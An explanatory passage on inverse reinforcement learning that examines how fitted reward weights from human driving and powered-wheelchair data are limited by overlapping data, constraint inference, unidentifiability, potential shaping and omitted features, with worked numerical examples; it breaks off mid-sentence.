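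The personal weights also predicted driving better than a single set of weights fitted to 20 drivers. After five seconds, the closest of the model's three most probable paths ended an average of 2.07 metres from the car's actual position with personal weights and 2.68 metres with shared ones. Overlap between the fitting and test data weakens this as evidence that drivers differ. The camera recorded each driver for only 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut that into 50 five-second pieces, which must overlap heavily. They picked 35 pieces at random for fitting and tested on the other 15, so most test pieces share several seconds of driving with the pieces used to fit that driver's weights.

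The rise in a model's error when a feature is removed is a better guide to that feature's importance than the size of its weight. The rise doesn't depend on the feature's units, though it does depend on which other features remain. Removing the interaction feature raised the shared model's error from 2.68 to 3.41 metres and the personal models' error from 2.07 to 2.20 metres. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) likewise reports that a courtesy feature improved the fit to recorded lane changes.

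*A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) summarises two other driving studies that drew different kinds of conclusions from their fits. In 2015 Kuderer and colleagues inferred individual styles from real motorway driving and showed that the policies for two people had different average acceleration and jerk. This compares the driving that the policies produce, so it doesn't require interpreting a weight. In 2020 Naumann and colleagues investigated how well cost functions can explain human driving. They tried various features, including forward acceleration and jerk, and took the fitted weights to show drivers' preferences among them. Strictly, those preferences are the rates at which drivers trade one of the included features against another.

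### Different prices on different roads

A trade-off inferred from driving on one kind of road may not hold on another. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) fitted weights on 12 features to human driving in a prototype car, separately for straight and curvy stretches. As they expected, the weights differed. This helps engineers, because a planner can switch weights when the road changes. But a penalty for sideways acceleration inferred on a straight road, where there is little of it to avoid, is a poor guide to how much the driver would accept on a bend.

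The final weights also depended on the starting weights. This doesn't normally happen in the basic maximum entropy method, where the demonstrations and the alternatives stay fixed. In Rosbach and colleagues' version, a planner uses the current weights to decide which candidate paths to keep, and the candidates closest to the human's drive then serve as the demonstrations. With weights that an engineer had tuned by hand, these selected paths were 7 per cent closer to the real drive than with random weights. So the engineer's opinion of good driving affected the data that the method used to infer the human driver's opinion.

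### Two powered chairs side by side

Because their drivers nearly always cruised, Morales and Ferreri added extra slow driving so that the fitted reward would penalize standing still. Without that penalty, moving might have earned the planner little extra reward. Most of the features measure the distance from a preferred value, such as the gap between the chairs, and two parked chairs can match nearly all of these values. Only the reward for progress along the route keeps the pair moving.

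The preferred values need as much care as the weights. The drivers' speeds cluster at 1.24 metres per second because the chairs could go no faster, so the cluster doesn't necessarily show a firm preference. The drivers' median speeds suggested a preferred speed of 1.09, but Morales and Ferreri judged this too low because the speed limiter had cut off higher speeds. They used 1.24 instead.

The gap between the chairs had two common values, 0.85 and 1.50 metres, because every pair kept switching between a staggered formation and riding abreast. A model with a single preferred gap puts it between the two, and so penalises both formations that people used. In simulation, the planner varied its sideways distance far less than the drivers did.

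Morales and Ferreri changed several of the fitted weights for the final planner. The fit compares three-second movements from a single instant, so it misses faults that build up over a whole run, such as the chairs swapping sides or spinning on the spot. Four of the eight weights they list are exactly 2, 3, 3 and 6, which suggests they set these by hand. This is a sensible way to build a planner, but it means the list reflects the engineers' corrections as well as the drivers' preferences.

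The fitted weights do contain evidence about people. Morales and Ferreri refitted the model ten times, each time leaving out one pair of drivers, and used it to rank the candidate movements for that pair. The drivers' actual movements ranked at 0.90 on average, where 1 is the top and 0.5 is chance. But the choice of features, preferred values and scales accounts for about 70 per cent of the model's improvement over chance. The average log probability of the drivers' choices was −4.77 for random choice, −3.79 with equal weights on all features and −3.35 with the fitted weights.

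### Prices and limits

The chairs' top speed was a limit, which a fixed weight per unit of speed doesn't describe well. People often think of safety as a limit too, and engineers tend to build it that way. Morales and Ferreri's planner carries out a movement only if the chair could still brake afterwards without touching anything, however well the movement scores. Rosbach and colleagues' planner also applies separate constraints when it picks the final path, and Sheng and colleagues added a constraint against following at less than 2 metres. In all three cases the engineers set the limits, and the inferred weights describe driving style within them.

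Constraint inference tries to learn the limits themselves from demonstrations. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a known reward and look for states, actions or features the expert seems to treat as forbidden. The probability of a permitted trajectory is still exp(reward) divided by Z, but Z is now the sum of exp(reward) over only the permitted trajectories. Banning something the expert never did makes Z smaller, so every demonstration becomes more probable. The best ban removes the most probability from the model's predictions without ruling out any demonstration.

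Suppose the three-manoeuvre driver has another option, E, which has a jerk of 1 and a delay of 1 but crosses a solid white line. With penalties of 1 for jerk and 0.5 for delay, the model gives E a 63 per cent probability, but the driver never chooses it. Adding a ban on E to the model makes each observed choice 2.7 times as probable, and ten choices together about 22,000 times as probable.

If the researcher ignores the line and fits penalties for jerk and delay alone, both come out negative (−1.24 for jerk and −0.94 for delay), which absurdly implies that the driver likes jolts and delay. This happens because the driver keeps refusing an option that is both quick and smooth, and a model with only these two penalties can't fit those refusals any other way.

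Constraint inference can detect a ban only on something the expert would otherwise have done. Under the model, an option F with a jerk of 6 and a delay of 4 would be chosen well under 1 per cent of the time, so banning it hardly changes the fit, and the method will not detect the ban even if there is one. Scobee and Sastry found this in a simulated grid where the rules forbade a diagonal move that led away from the goal. The method missed the rule because agents would almost never have made that move anyway.

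The opposite error is to infer too many constraints. An unrestricted search would ban everything the expert did not do, because that makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual remedy as a trade-off between the probability of the demonstrations and the number of constraints. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. They tested this on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The baseline reward came from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The method found the obstacle, but it also inferred three constraints that didn't exist.

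Even a correctly inferred limit may not reflect the expert's priorities. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never goes above 100 kilometres per hour because of the speed limit and never accelerates at more than 4 metres per second squared because its engine can't. Their method treats both as constraints, although only the speed limit involves a decision by the driver.

People who obey the same rules can have different tastes. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer one set of limits for everybody and separate weights for each type of expert. They tested the method on simulated grids where one expert preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. Given ten paths from each expert, the method inferred the ban on water and both preferences, but it also banned some dry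 squares that neither expert had visited. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold for banning a square is too low, the method will ban squares that the experts merely disliked.

Their method also gave water a negative weight for both experts, which is hard to interpret. Once the method has banned every water square, no permitted path contains water, so the water weight cancels, just as the noise from the rough road does. The weight's value must be left over from before the ban.

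### Telling a limit from a high price

A very high penalty leads to almost the same behaviour as an absolute limit. If crossing the white line carries a penalty of 6, the driver will choose E about 0.4 per cent of the time, and there is a 65 per cent chance of seeing no crossings in 100 choices. A thousand choices without a crossing would make a penalty of 6 implausible, but would be expected with a penalty of 12. More data of this kind keep raising the lowest plausible penalty, but they never show that the driver treats the line as an absolute limit.

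The two lead to different behaviour when the driver has more to gain by crossing the line. Suppose a queue adds 20 units of delay to A, B and C but not to E. A driver with a penalty of 6 now crosses the line 99 per cent of the time, while a driver with an absolute limit stays in the queue. Recordings can therefore distinguish an absolute limit from a finite penalty only if the expert sometimes had a lot to gain by crossing the line. Such recordings are rare for safety rules, and few researchers would want to arrange them.

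Many real rules are soft limits. Drivers generally keep to the speed limit but sometimes exceed it, and neither of these methods can infer such a rule as a constraint. Scobee and Sastry's method needs every demonstration to comply, so a single violation prevents it from inferring the rule. Shah and colleagues list soft limits among the things their method can't infer. A weighted penalty describes these rules better, provided the demonstrations include enough violations to estimate the weight.

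### Reporting a weight

A researcher can soundly report an exchange rate, its uncertainty, and the range over which the expert's choices support it. For the original three manoeuvres, the researcher might write, "With jerk between 1 and 3 units and delay between 1 and 4, the driver accepts about two units of delay to avoid one unit of jerk." This rate doesn't depend on the driver's sharpness, and readers can convert it to other units. It doesn't cover an emergency stop with a jerk of 10, because nobody has seen the driver choose or refuse one.

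The ratio of the two weights is often known more precisely than either weight. After a thousand choices in the original shares, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.6 to 1.4 for the penalty on jerk and about 0.24 to 0.76 for the penalty on delay, but only about 1.8 to 2.5 for their ratio. Overestimating the driver's sharpness raises both weights, so their errors mostly rise and fall together, and dividing one weight by the other removes most of this shared error.

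More data can reduce uncertainty about one driver, but not variation among drivers. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) infer a distribution of cost functions instead of a single one for all drivers. In their user study, the driving styles that the method extracted matched the participants' own interpretations.

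Comparisons between experts are easier to defend than statements about one expert, as long as the features and their units are the same for everyone. Sheng and colleagues compared 42 drivers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, as they followed other cars at 18 metres per second or more. They divided speed and following distance into five bands each and gave every combination its own weight, so they didn't have to assume that every metre matters equally. They rescaled each driver's weights to lie between −1 and 1, which largely removes differences in sharpness. The drivers fell into four groups. One group liked to drive fast and close to the car ahead, for example, while two groups preferred the same moderate speed but different distances. They also tried to assign seven other drivers to these groups from only a few recordings of each, and at best got six right.

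These comparisons are still limited evidence about safety. The closest band covers every distance up to 24 metres, so following at 5 metres earns a driver the same reward as following at 20. The differences between groups may also reflect the traffic. One group seemed to prefer low speed with a short gap, but Sheng and colleagues remark that people usually drive this way when the road is busy. To attribute the difference to the drivers, a researcher would have to compare them in similar traffic.

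## Why different rewards can explain the same behaviour

If the reward is zero everywhere, every way of driving earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. The zero reward therefore fits any recording if the model assumes an optimal expert. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that more recordings can't solve this. A driver with no preferences may drive in any way, including exactly like a driver who cares about safety, so an algorithm that always recognised a lack of preferences would misjudge the careful driver. The model of noisy choice can rule out the zero reward, because under that reward it predicts that the driver chooses actions at random.

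Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step does too, provided the task never ends. If a trip ends on arrival, a bonus for every step can make a slower route optimal. Amin and Singh compare rescaling to counting in cents instead of dollars. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an optimal agent behaves the same way under either set in every environment. These changes don't affect how one difference in reward compares with another, so they distort a description of someone's priorities very little. Other changes can reverse the description without changing the behaviour.

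### A bonus that the driver pays back

Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up training, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer, potential shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be anything. The new reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is

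R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a driver can get from the start to the destination in two steps, through either the slow lane or the fast lane. Arriving earns 10, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Now give the slow lane a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0. Entering the slow lane then earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and going from there to the destination earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 8.

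| Route | Reward function | First step | Second step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lane | Original | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Slow lane | Shaped | 1.8 | 8 | 9 |
| Fast lane | Either | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The shaped total for the slow lane is 1.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 9, the same as before. The driver gains 1.8 on entering the lane and loses 2 on leaving it, which is discounted to 1.8 because it comes one step later. Staying in the lane for an extra step gives a shaped reward of −0.2, and the total for that slower trip is 8.1 under both rewards. In general, shaping adds the potential of each state along the way once and subtracts it once, and the two amounts cancel after discounting. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it shifts the total of every policy by the same amount.

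Someone who read the shaped reward as the driver's preferences would conclude that the driver likes the slow lane. A potential of −2 would suggest the opposite, because the reward would be −1.8 for entering the lane and 12 for going on to the destination, but the discounted total would still be 9. All three rewards rank every policy identically, so recordings from this road cannot distinguish between them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simpler example in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

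Without the charge for leaving the slow lane, the bonus of 3 for entering it would change the best policy. Driving straight through would earn 3 + 9 = 12, but weaving in and out of the lane for ever would earn 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so a driver following the best policy would never arrive. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known faults in reward design to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They also prove that, apart from positive scaling, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

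### The rewards that remain possible

Unlimited recordings would reveal the expert's policy in every state the expert reaches. A reward is identifiable if knowing that policy is enough to determine it. Usually more than one reward fits the policy equally well, and researchers call these rewards the feasible set. The set depends on the assumed model of how the expert chooses actions.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the feasible set under the maximum causal entropy model. This is the version of maximum entropy that Ziebart and colleagues corrected in 2010 for uncertain outcomes. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward gives the states those values and also produces the expert's policy π:

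r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here λ is the amount of noise in the expert's choices (the inverse of the sharpness β), and E averages over the states that the action can lead to. Suppose that a different driver takes the slow lane on 70 per cent of trips and the fast lane on 30 per cent. With λ = 1, and values of zero for the start, the fast lane and the destination, three choices for the value of the slow lane give these rewards:

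| Value of the slow lane | Reward for entering the slow lane | Reward for going on from it | Reward for entering the fast lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.44 | −2 | −1.20 |
| 0 | −0.36 | 0 | −1.20 |
| 2 | −2.16 | 2 | −1.20 |

In the top row, the driver enjoys moving into the slow lane and dislikes what follows. The reward in the middle row is just the logarithm of how often the driver makes each choice. In the bottom row, the driver dislikes moving into the slow lane even more than moving into the fast lane, but does it for what follows. All three rewards produce the 70 per cent exactly. A policy reflects only the sum of immediate and future rewards, and Cao and colleagues describe separating the two as the basic difficulty of IRL.

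With 1,000 states and five actions in each, a researcher has to find 5,000 rewards. The policy provides only four independent numbers per state, or 4,000 in total, because the five action probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves 1,000 numbers, one for each state, that the researcher can choose freely.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the analysis to rewards that also depend on the next state, and compare three behavioural models. If the expert is optimal, the researcher can again pick any value for each state. The expert's actions must earn exactly that value, counting both the immediate reward and what follows, and every other action must earn less. It doesn't matter how much less. In symbols, a reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as the true reward R₁ whenever some function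 Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under R₁. (This assumes that an expert with several equally good actions uses all of them.)

An expert whose choices vary reveals more about the strength of their preferences than one who always chooses the same way. If a driver always takes the slow lane, the fast lane could be slightly worse or a thousand times worse. If the driver takes the slow lane 70 per cent of the time, the model of noisy choice implies that the slow lane is worth log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more than the fast lane. This estimate depends entirely on the assumed form of the noise, so it could be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

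Skalse and colleagues prove that Ramachandran and Amir's model of noisy choice leaves the same ambiguity as maximum causal entropy. Under either model, with the sharpness known, the feasible set contains exactly the rewards of the form

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + D(s, a, s′), where E[D(s, a, s′)] = 0

The first addition is potential shaping. The second, D, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose one lane change in ten ends in a close call. A reward of −1 for every lane change has the same average as a reward of 0 for a smooth change and −10 for a close call. Both therefore predict the same driving, but one implies that the driver dislikes changing lanes and the other that the driver dislikes close calls.

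Recordings also contain no evidence about states that can't be reached from where the expert starts. An optimal expert may visit only a few of the reachable states, which leaves even more of the reward undetermined. Rewards elsewhere can then take almost any value, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the expert's path. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for maximum entropy behaviour to very general states and actions, including continuous ones such as a car's position and speed. There too, if the environment is fixed and the reward depends only on the state and action, rewards that explain the same behaviour can differ only by potential shaping and by changes in states the expert never visits.

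### The same road and a different road

Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless when every reward in the feasible set leads to the same result in the intended use. It is harmless, for example, for an engineer who wants the best policy for the road where the recordings were made.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is a longer study that includes these results and is written mainly for people who want to understand an expert's motives. The ambiguity matters to them even if the road never changes, because "likes the slow lane" and "doesn't care about the slow lane" are different findings.

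Engineers face the problem when they move the reward to a new environment. Suppose the slow lane becomes busy, so that half of all attempts to enter it fail and leave the car at the start. Under the original reward, a driver who keeps trying for the slow lane earns 8.2 on average, and the fast lane still earns 9, so the driver should take the fast lane. The shaped reward gives exactly the same result if it adds the 1.8 only when the car changes lane. If it adds 1.8 for every attempt, successful or not, then persisting earns 9.8, and a car using that reward would keep trying to enter the slow lane.

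The recordings from the old road can't show which version is right, because no attempt failed there. Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers every environment, but only for rewards that follow the potential formula on every transition, including ones that never occurred in the recordings. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action has different consequences in the new environment, then for any average reward, the feasible set includes a reward function that gives the action that average there. They add that this result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Rewards that depend only on the state and action are more constrained, but they can still fail, as the example of the car that keeps trying for the busy lane shows.

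### Watching the same expert in several environments

A few recordings from the busy road would also distinguish the rewards, which no number of recordings from the old road could do. On the busy road, an optimal driver with the original reward would take the fast lane, while one who earned 1.8 for each attempt would keep trying for the slow lane.

Amin and Singh turned this idea into a method in which the researcher chooses the environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y. Moving the walls shows that the agent also values y. Moving them again shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which gives some idea of how the two rewards compare.

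A researcher who could design any environment would need few of them to estimate an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by giving the agent choices between pairs of states. Then, in each remaining state, it lets the agent either stay there for ever or take a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 60 per cent, the reward of its present state lies 60 per cent of the way from the worst to the best. Each environment can test all the states at once, and each test halves the range in which a state's reward could lie. With this procedure, about 27 environments would be enough to estimate the rewards of 1,000 states to within a hundredth of the full range.

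Nobody can build such environments for a real driver, so Amin and Singh also tested a weaker version in which the researcher could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best of the many methods they tried. That average fell to 0.97 with 25 randomly chosen mazes, and to 0.27 when the algorithm chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. The agent in these tests was simulated and always behaved optimally, and the researcher saw what it would do from every square.

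Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough to tell such rewards apart under the maximum causal entropy model. The experts must have the same reward but differ in either the effects of their actions or their discount factors. Suppose another driver has the rewards from the slow-lane table but a discount factor of 0.5. Under the original reward, each lane is worth 5, so this driver would use them equally. Under the shaped reward, the slow lane is worth 1.8 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.8, so with a sharpness of 1 the driver would choose it 69 per cent of the time. The researcher must know both discount factors to make this comparison.

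The two environments must differ in the right ways for the reward to be identified. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states Cao and colleagues' condition in terms of potentials. The reward can't be identified if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong reward. This can easily happen. The busy slow lane shows whether the driver likes that lane, but a reward with a potential added on the fast lane would still fit the recordings from both roads, because nothing about the fast lane has changed.

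If the condition holds, either the reward is determined up to an added constant or no single reward fits both policies. The second result is also useful, because it shows that some assumption is wrong. In practice, the environments must also differ enough. Cao and colleagues warn that the calculation can be unstable, in which case small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

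All of this relies on the expert having the same reward in every environment. That is reasonable for a mouse looking for food in two mazes on the same day. It is less certain for a driver in town and on a mountain road, and Rosbach and colleagues got different weights when they fitted straight and curvy roads separately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead combines recordings from several imperfect experts. The method discards any reward under which at least one expert's behaviour would fall too far short of the best. It also relies on all the experts having the same reward.

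### Picking one reward from the feasible set

Demonstrations often come from only one environment, but a machine still needs a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that many methods use an arbitrary member of the feasible set. The machine will do well in a new environment if the chosen reward happens to be the expert's, but may do badly otherwise.

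Lazzati and Metelli propose using an average instead, as Ramachandran and Amir did. The average depends on the prior. The obvious prior, which counts every reward between −1 and 1 equally, favours some policies before anyone has seen a demonstration, because those policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others. Lazzati and Metelli adjust the range of rewards until every policy has an equal share. They then take the centre of the part that fits the expert, which they call the centroid.

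For the maximum causal entropy model, the centroid is log π(a | s), apart from its scale. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the feasible rewards differ only in the values v(s), which cancel in the average because the adjusted range spreads them evenly on both sides of zero. For the driver who takes the slow lane 70 per cent of the time, this leaves the middle row of the table, −0.36 and −1.20. The average of the feasible rewards therefore only describes what the driver did.

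The centroid for an optimal expert also rewards literal imitation, giving 1 for doing what the expert did in each state the expert visited and 0 for doing anything else there. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroids in simulated grids where the effects of the arrow actions were reversed, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies repeated the expert's actions as much as possible. This may be a sensible compromise for a machine with no other information, but it would poorly reflect the priorities of a person who had pressed "right" in order to go right.

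Another option is to prepare for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the answer whose largest possible error, over all the rewards in the feasible set, is as small as possible:

minimise over x: the maximum over r in the feasible set of loss(r, x)

Here x is whatever the user needs, such as a policy or a number, and the loss measures how bad x would be if r were the true reward. For example, a simulated person, Alice, moves along a three-lane road with objects on it, and values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm doesn't know these values. It has to use only one demonstration and five comparisons to estimate how much more Alice values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39.

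The rewards that fit this evidence give differences ranging from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. This makes it safer to act on than the difference given by an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, which could be wrong by as much as 1.64. But because the range includes both negative and positive differences, we can't tell from this evidence which policy Alice prefers.

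### How a short feature list makes the weights unique

Despite the ambiguity described above, the fits to the three-manoeuvre driver gave a single pair of penalties because the feature list had already excluded most of the feasible set.

The driver for whom arriving earns 10 might be recorded using the two lanes equally often. Suppose a researcher includes a feature for entering the slow lane, with weight e, but none for leaving it. Under the model of noisy choice, equal use means equal totals, so 9 + e = 9 and e must be 0. This is the only weight that fits, and it seems to show that the driver doesn't care about the slow lane.

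Adding a feature for leaving the slow lane, with weight l, changes the condition to e + 0.9l = 0, because leaving comes one step later. The original reward (e = 0, l = 0) satisfies this condition, as do the two shaped rewards (e = 1.8, l = −2 and e = −1.8, l = 2) and infinitely many other pairs of weights. The recordings are the same in both fits, so the first fit gave a single answer only because it assumed that leaving the lane has no reward of its own.

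Potential shaping can change the weights only if γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is a weighted sum of the listed features. A car has thousands of possible states, so with three features, usually no potential meets this condition except those that change nothing. In the three-manoeuvre fit, adding a third feature would have left three penalties to find from only two equations.

Other assumptions can have the same effect. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time, and select the one in the feasible set that changes least often or needs the fewest features. Cao and colleagues analyse rewards that depend on the state but not the action. Under that assumption, equal use of the two lanes would mean that being in either lane is equally rewarding, and the reward could not include a bonus for entering one of them. They also show that many policies fit no reward of this kind, so recordings can sometimes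 disprove the assumption.

A researcher's knowledge of drivers may give good grounds for a short list. Few drivers care about leaving a lane, and an explanation that needs a bonus for entering a lane and an exactly equal penalty for leaving it is hard to believe. A good fit doesn't strengthen those grounds, because the shaped rewards that the list excludes would have fitted the same recordings equally well.

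## How the list of features determines the result

With a short feature list, inference can produce a single set of weights even when the expert responds to something that isn't listed. In that case, the weights don't measure how the expert trades the listed features against each other.

### Leaving out jerk

The driver with three manoeuvres has a penalty of 1 for a unit of jerk and 0.5 for a unit of delay. If the recordings contain no measure of jerk, the researcher can list only delay, and the fit has to match the driver's average delay of 2.53 by adjusting one weight. Someone who chose at random would average 2.33, and a model with any penalty on delay would average less, so only a reward for delay can match the driver. The fitted penalty is −0.13, which seems to show that the driver mildly enjoys delay.

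In fact, the driver puts up with delay to avoid jerk. A is the smoothest manoeuvre and also the slowest, while B is the roughest and the quickest. Without jerk on the list, a preference for smooth manoeuvres looks like a preference for slow ones. Listing jerk alone causes a similar error, and the penalty for jerk falls to less than a quarter of its true size:

| Features on the list | Penalty for jerk | Penalty for delay | Predicted shares of A, B, C |
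|---|---|---|---|
| Jerk and delay | 1 | 0.5 | 38%, 23%, 38% |
| Delay only | – | −0.13 | 41%, 28%, 32% |
| Jerk only | 0.23 | – | 41%, 26%, 33% |

The shorter lists don't reproduce the driver's shares exactly, so a researcher who compares predicted and observed shares might notice that something is missing. But with only a hundred choices, a standard statistical test would usually fail to detect the mismatch.

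### A perfect fit to the wrong features

Another driver minds only the risk that the car behind will hit them, not jerk or delay. Their penalty is 1 per unit of risk, which the researcher hasn't listed as a feature. Manoeuvres A, B and C have risks of 3, 3.5 and 3. These equal the first driver's total penalties for the same manoeuvres, so the two drivers choose each manoeuvre equally often. The fit again returns a penalty of 1 for jerk and 0.5 for delay, and this time it matches the shares perfectly.

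Three shares provide only two independent ratios, and two weights can reproduce any two ratios here. The match was therefore certain to be perfect before the researcher saw any data, so it is no evidence that the list of features is right.

The error appears when the driver gets a new option. Let D now stand for a manoeuvre that is smooth and quick but cuts in just ahead of the car behind:

| Manoeuvre | Jerk | Delay | Risk | Share predicted from jerk and delay | Driver's actual share |
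|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 14% | 36% |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 9% | 22% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 14% | 36% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 5 | 63% | 5% |

A car that used the fitted penalties would make its most dangerous manoeuvre nearly two-thirds of the time. Refitting the penalties for jerk and delay to the new choices doesn't help. Both come out negative (−0.70 and −0.59), as they did for the driver who wouldn't cross the white line.

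Adding risk to the list would not have shown what the driver minds while the only options were A, B and C. Penalties of 1 for jerk, 0.5 for delay and 0 for risk fit those choices perfectly, but so do 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Once D is available, only 0, 0 and 1 fit. The researcher needs both the right feature on the list and a situation that separates it from the others.

### The general rule

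In regression, statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. Suppose an outcome depends on X with coefficient β₁ and on Z with coefficient β₂, but the analyst leaves out Z. The lecture notes *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) give the error in the estimate of β₁ as β₂ × δ, where δ is how much Z tends to change when X rises by one unit.

The same reasoning works for penalties. Let z be the omitted feature and u its true penalty. Among the options in one situation, z can be split into a constant c, parts that rise and fall with the listed features f₁ and f₂, and a remainder e:

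z = c + δ₁f₁ + δ₂f₂ + e

An option's total penalty is then

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + uz = (w₁ + uδ₁)f₁ + (w₂ + uδ₂)f₂ + uc + ue

The constant uc is the same for every option, so it cancels. If the remainder is zero, the fit returns w₁ + uδ₁ and w₂ + uδ₂ instead of w₁ and w₂. For the driver who minds only risk, w₁ and w₂ are zero and u is 1. Risk equals jerk plus half the delay in each of the three original manoeuvres, so δ₁ is 1 and δ₂ is 0.5, which are the penalties the fit returned.

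The rule also explains the driver who seemed to like delay. Across the three manoeuvres, each extra unit of delay goes with about 0.64 fewer units of jerk. The rule therefore predicts a penalty of 0.5 − 0.64 = −0.14, close to the fitted −0.13. (It is only an approximation when there is a remainder.)

The direction of the error depends on whether the expert likes or dislikes the omitted feature, and on whether that feature tends to rise or fall with a listed one. If the expert dislikes the omitted feature and the two rise together, the listed feature's penalty will be too high. If one tends to fall as the other rises, the penalty will be too low and may even turn into a reward.

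The inferred weights depend on how the features vary among the options in each situation. If heavy traffic raises the risk of every manoeuvre by the same amount, the increase goes into the constant and doesn't affect the inferred weights. The δs can also change from road to road. On a road where smooth manoeuvres were the risky ones, the driver who minds only risk would seem to like jerk. Omitted features may therefore partly explain why Rosbach and colleagues got different weights on straight and curvy roads.

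### Omitted features unrelated to the list

An omitted feature that is unrelated to the listed ones has δs of zero. Leaving it out is harmless in linear regression, but not in the model of noisy choice, which has the same form as logistic regression. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) explains that randomisation protects the estimated effect of a treatment from omitted variables in a linear model, but not in a logistic one.

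The remainder e causes the trouble. One can picture noisy choice as a driver who adds a random amount to each option's total penalty and then takes the option with the lowest result. At a sharpness of 1, these random amounts have a variance of about 1.64. A researcher who hasn't listed z can't distinguish ue from this noise, so the driver seems less consistent. As *Logistic regression models for aggregated data* (2019) derives for logistic choice, the part of an omitted variable that varies with the listed ones goes into their coefficients, while the rest joins the noise and rescales all of them. If ue has variance σ², then roughly

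fitted weight ≈ √(1.64 / (1.64 + σ²)) × (w + uδ)

With a variance of 1, every fitted weight shrinks by about 21 per cent.

Simulations of friendship networks give a similar figure. In *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, Gotthardt and Steglich (2026) simulated 50 people who occasionally got a chance to add or drop a friend. The probability of each change had the same form as in the maximum entropy model. Two of the features were whether the friendship would be mutual and how many friends the two people shared. When they left out an unrelated feature that contributed a variance of 1, the weights on these two features both fell by about 23 per cent, so the exchange rate between them hardly changed.

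In another set of simulations, people preferred friends who were similar to themselves, and the researchers left that preference out of the list of features. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it tends to produce mutual friendships. This time the weight on mutual friendship rose by about an eighth. The weight on shared friends fell by 12 per cent on average, but it varied too much between simulations to rule out no change.

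The exact percentages may not apply to driving, because Gotthardt and Steglich's method uses observations of the network at only two moments and also has to estimate how often people got a chance to change it. The distinction between related and unrelated features is still useful. Omitting an unrelated feature makes the expert look less consistent but leaves the exchange rates roughly intact, while omitting a related one can change them.

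### Matching only the features on the list

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, that a robot with the expert's feature counts performs as well as the expert, holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out what remains of it when the learner lacks some of the expert's features. If the learner matches the expert perfectly on the features it has, then

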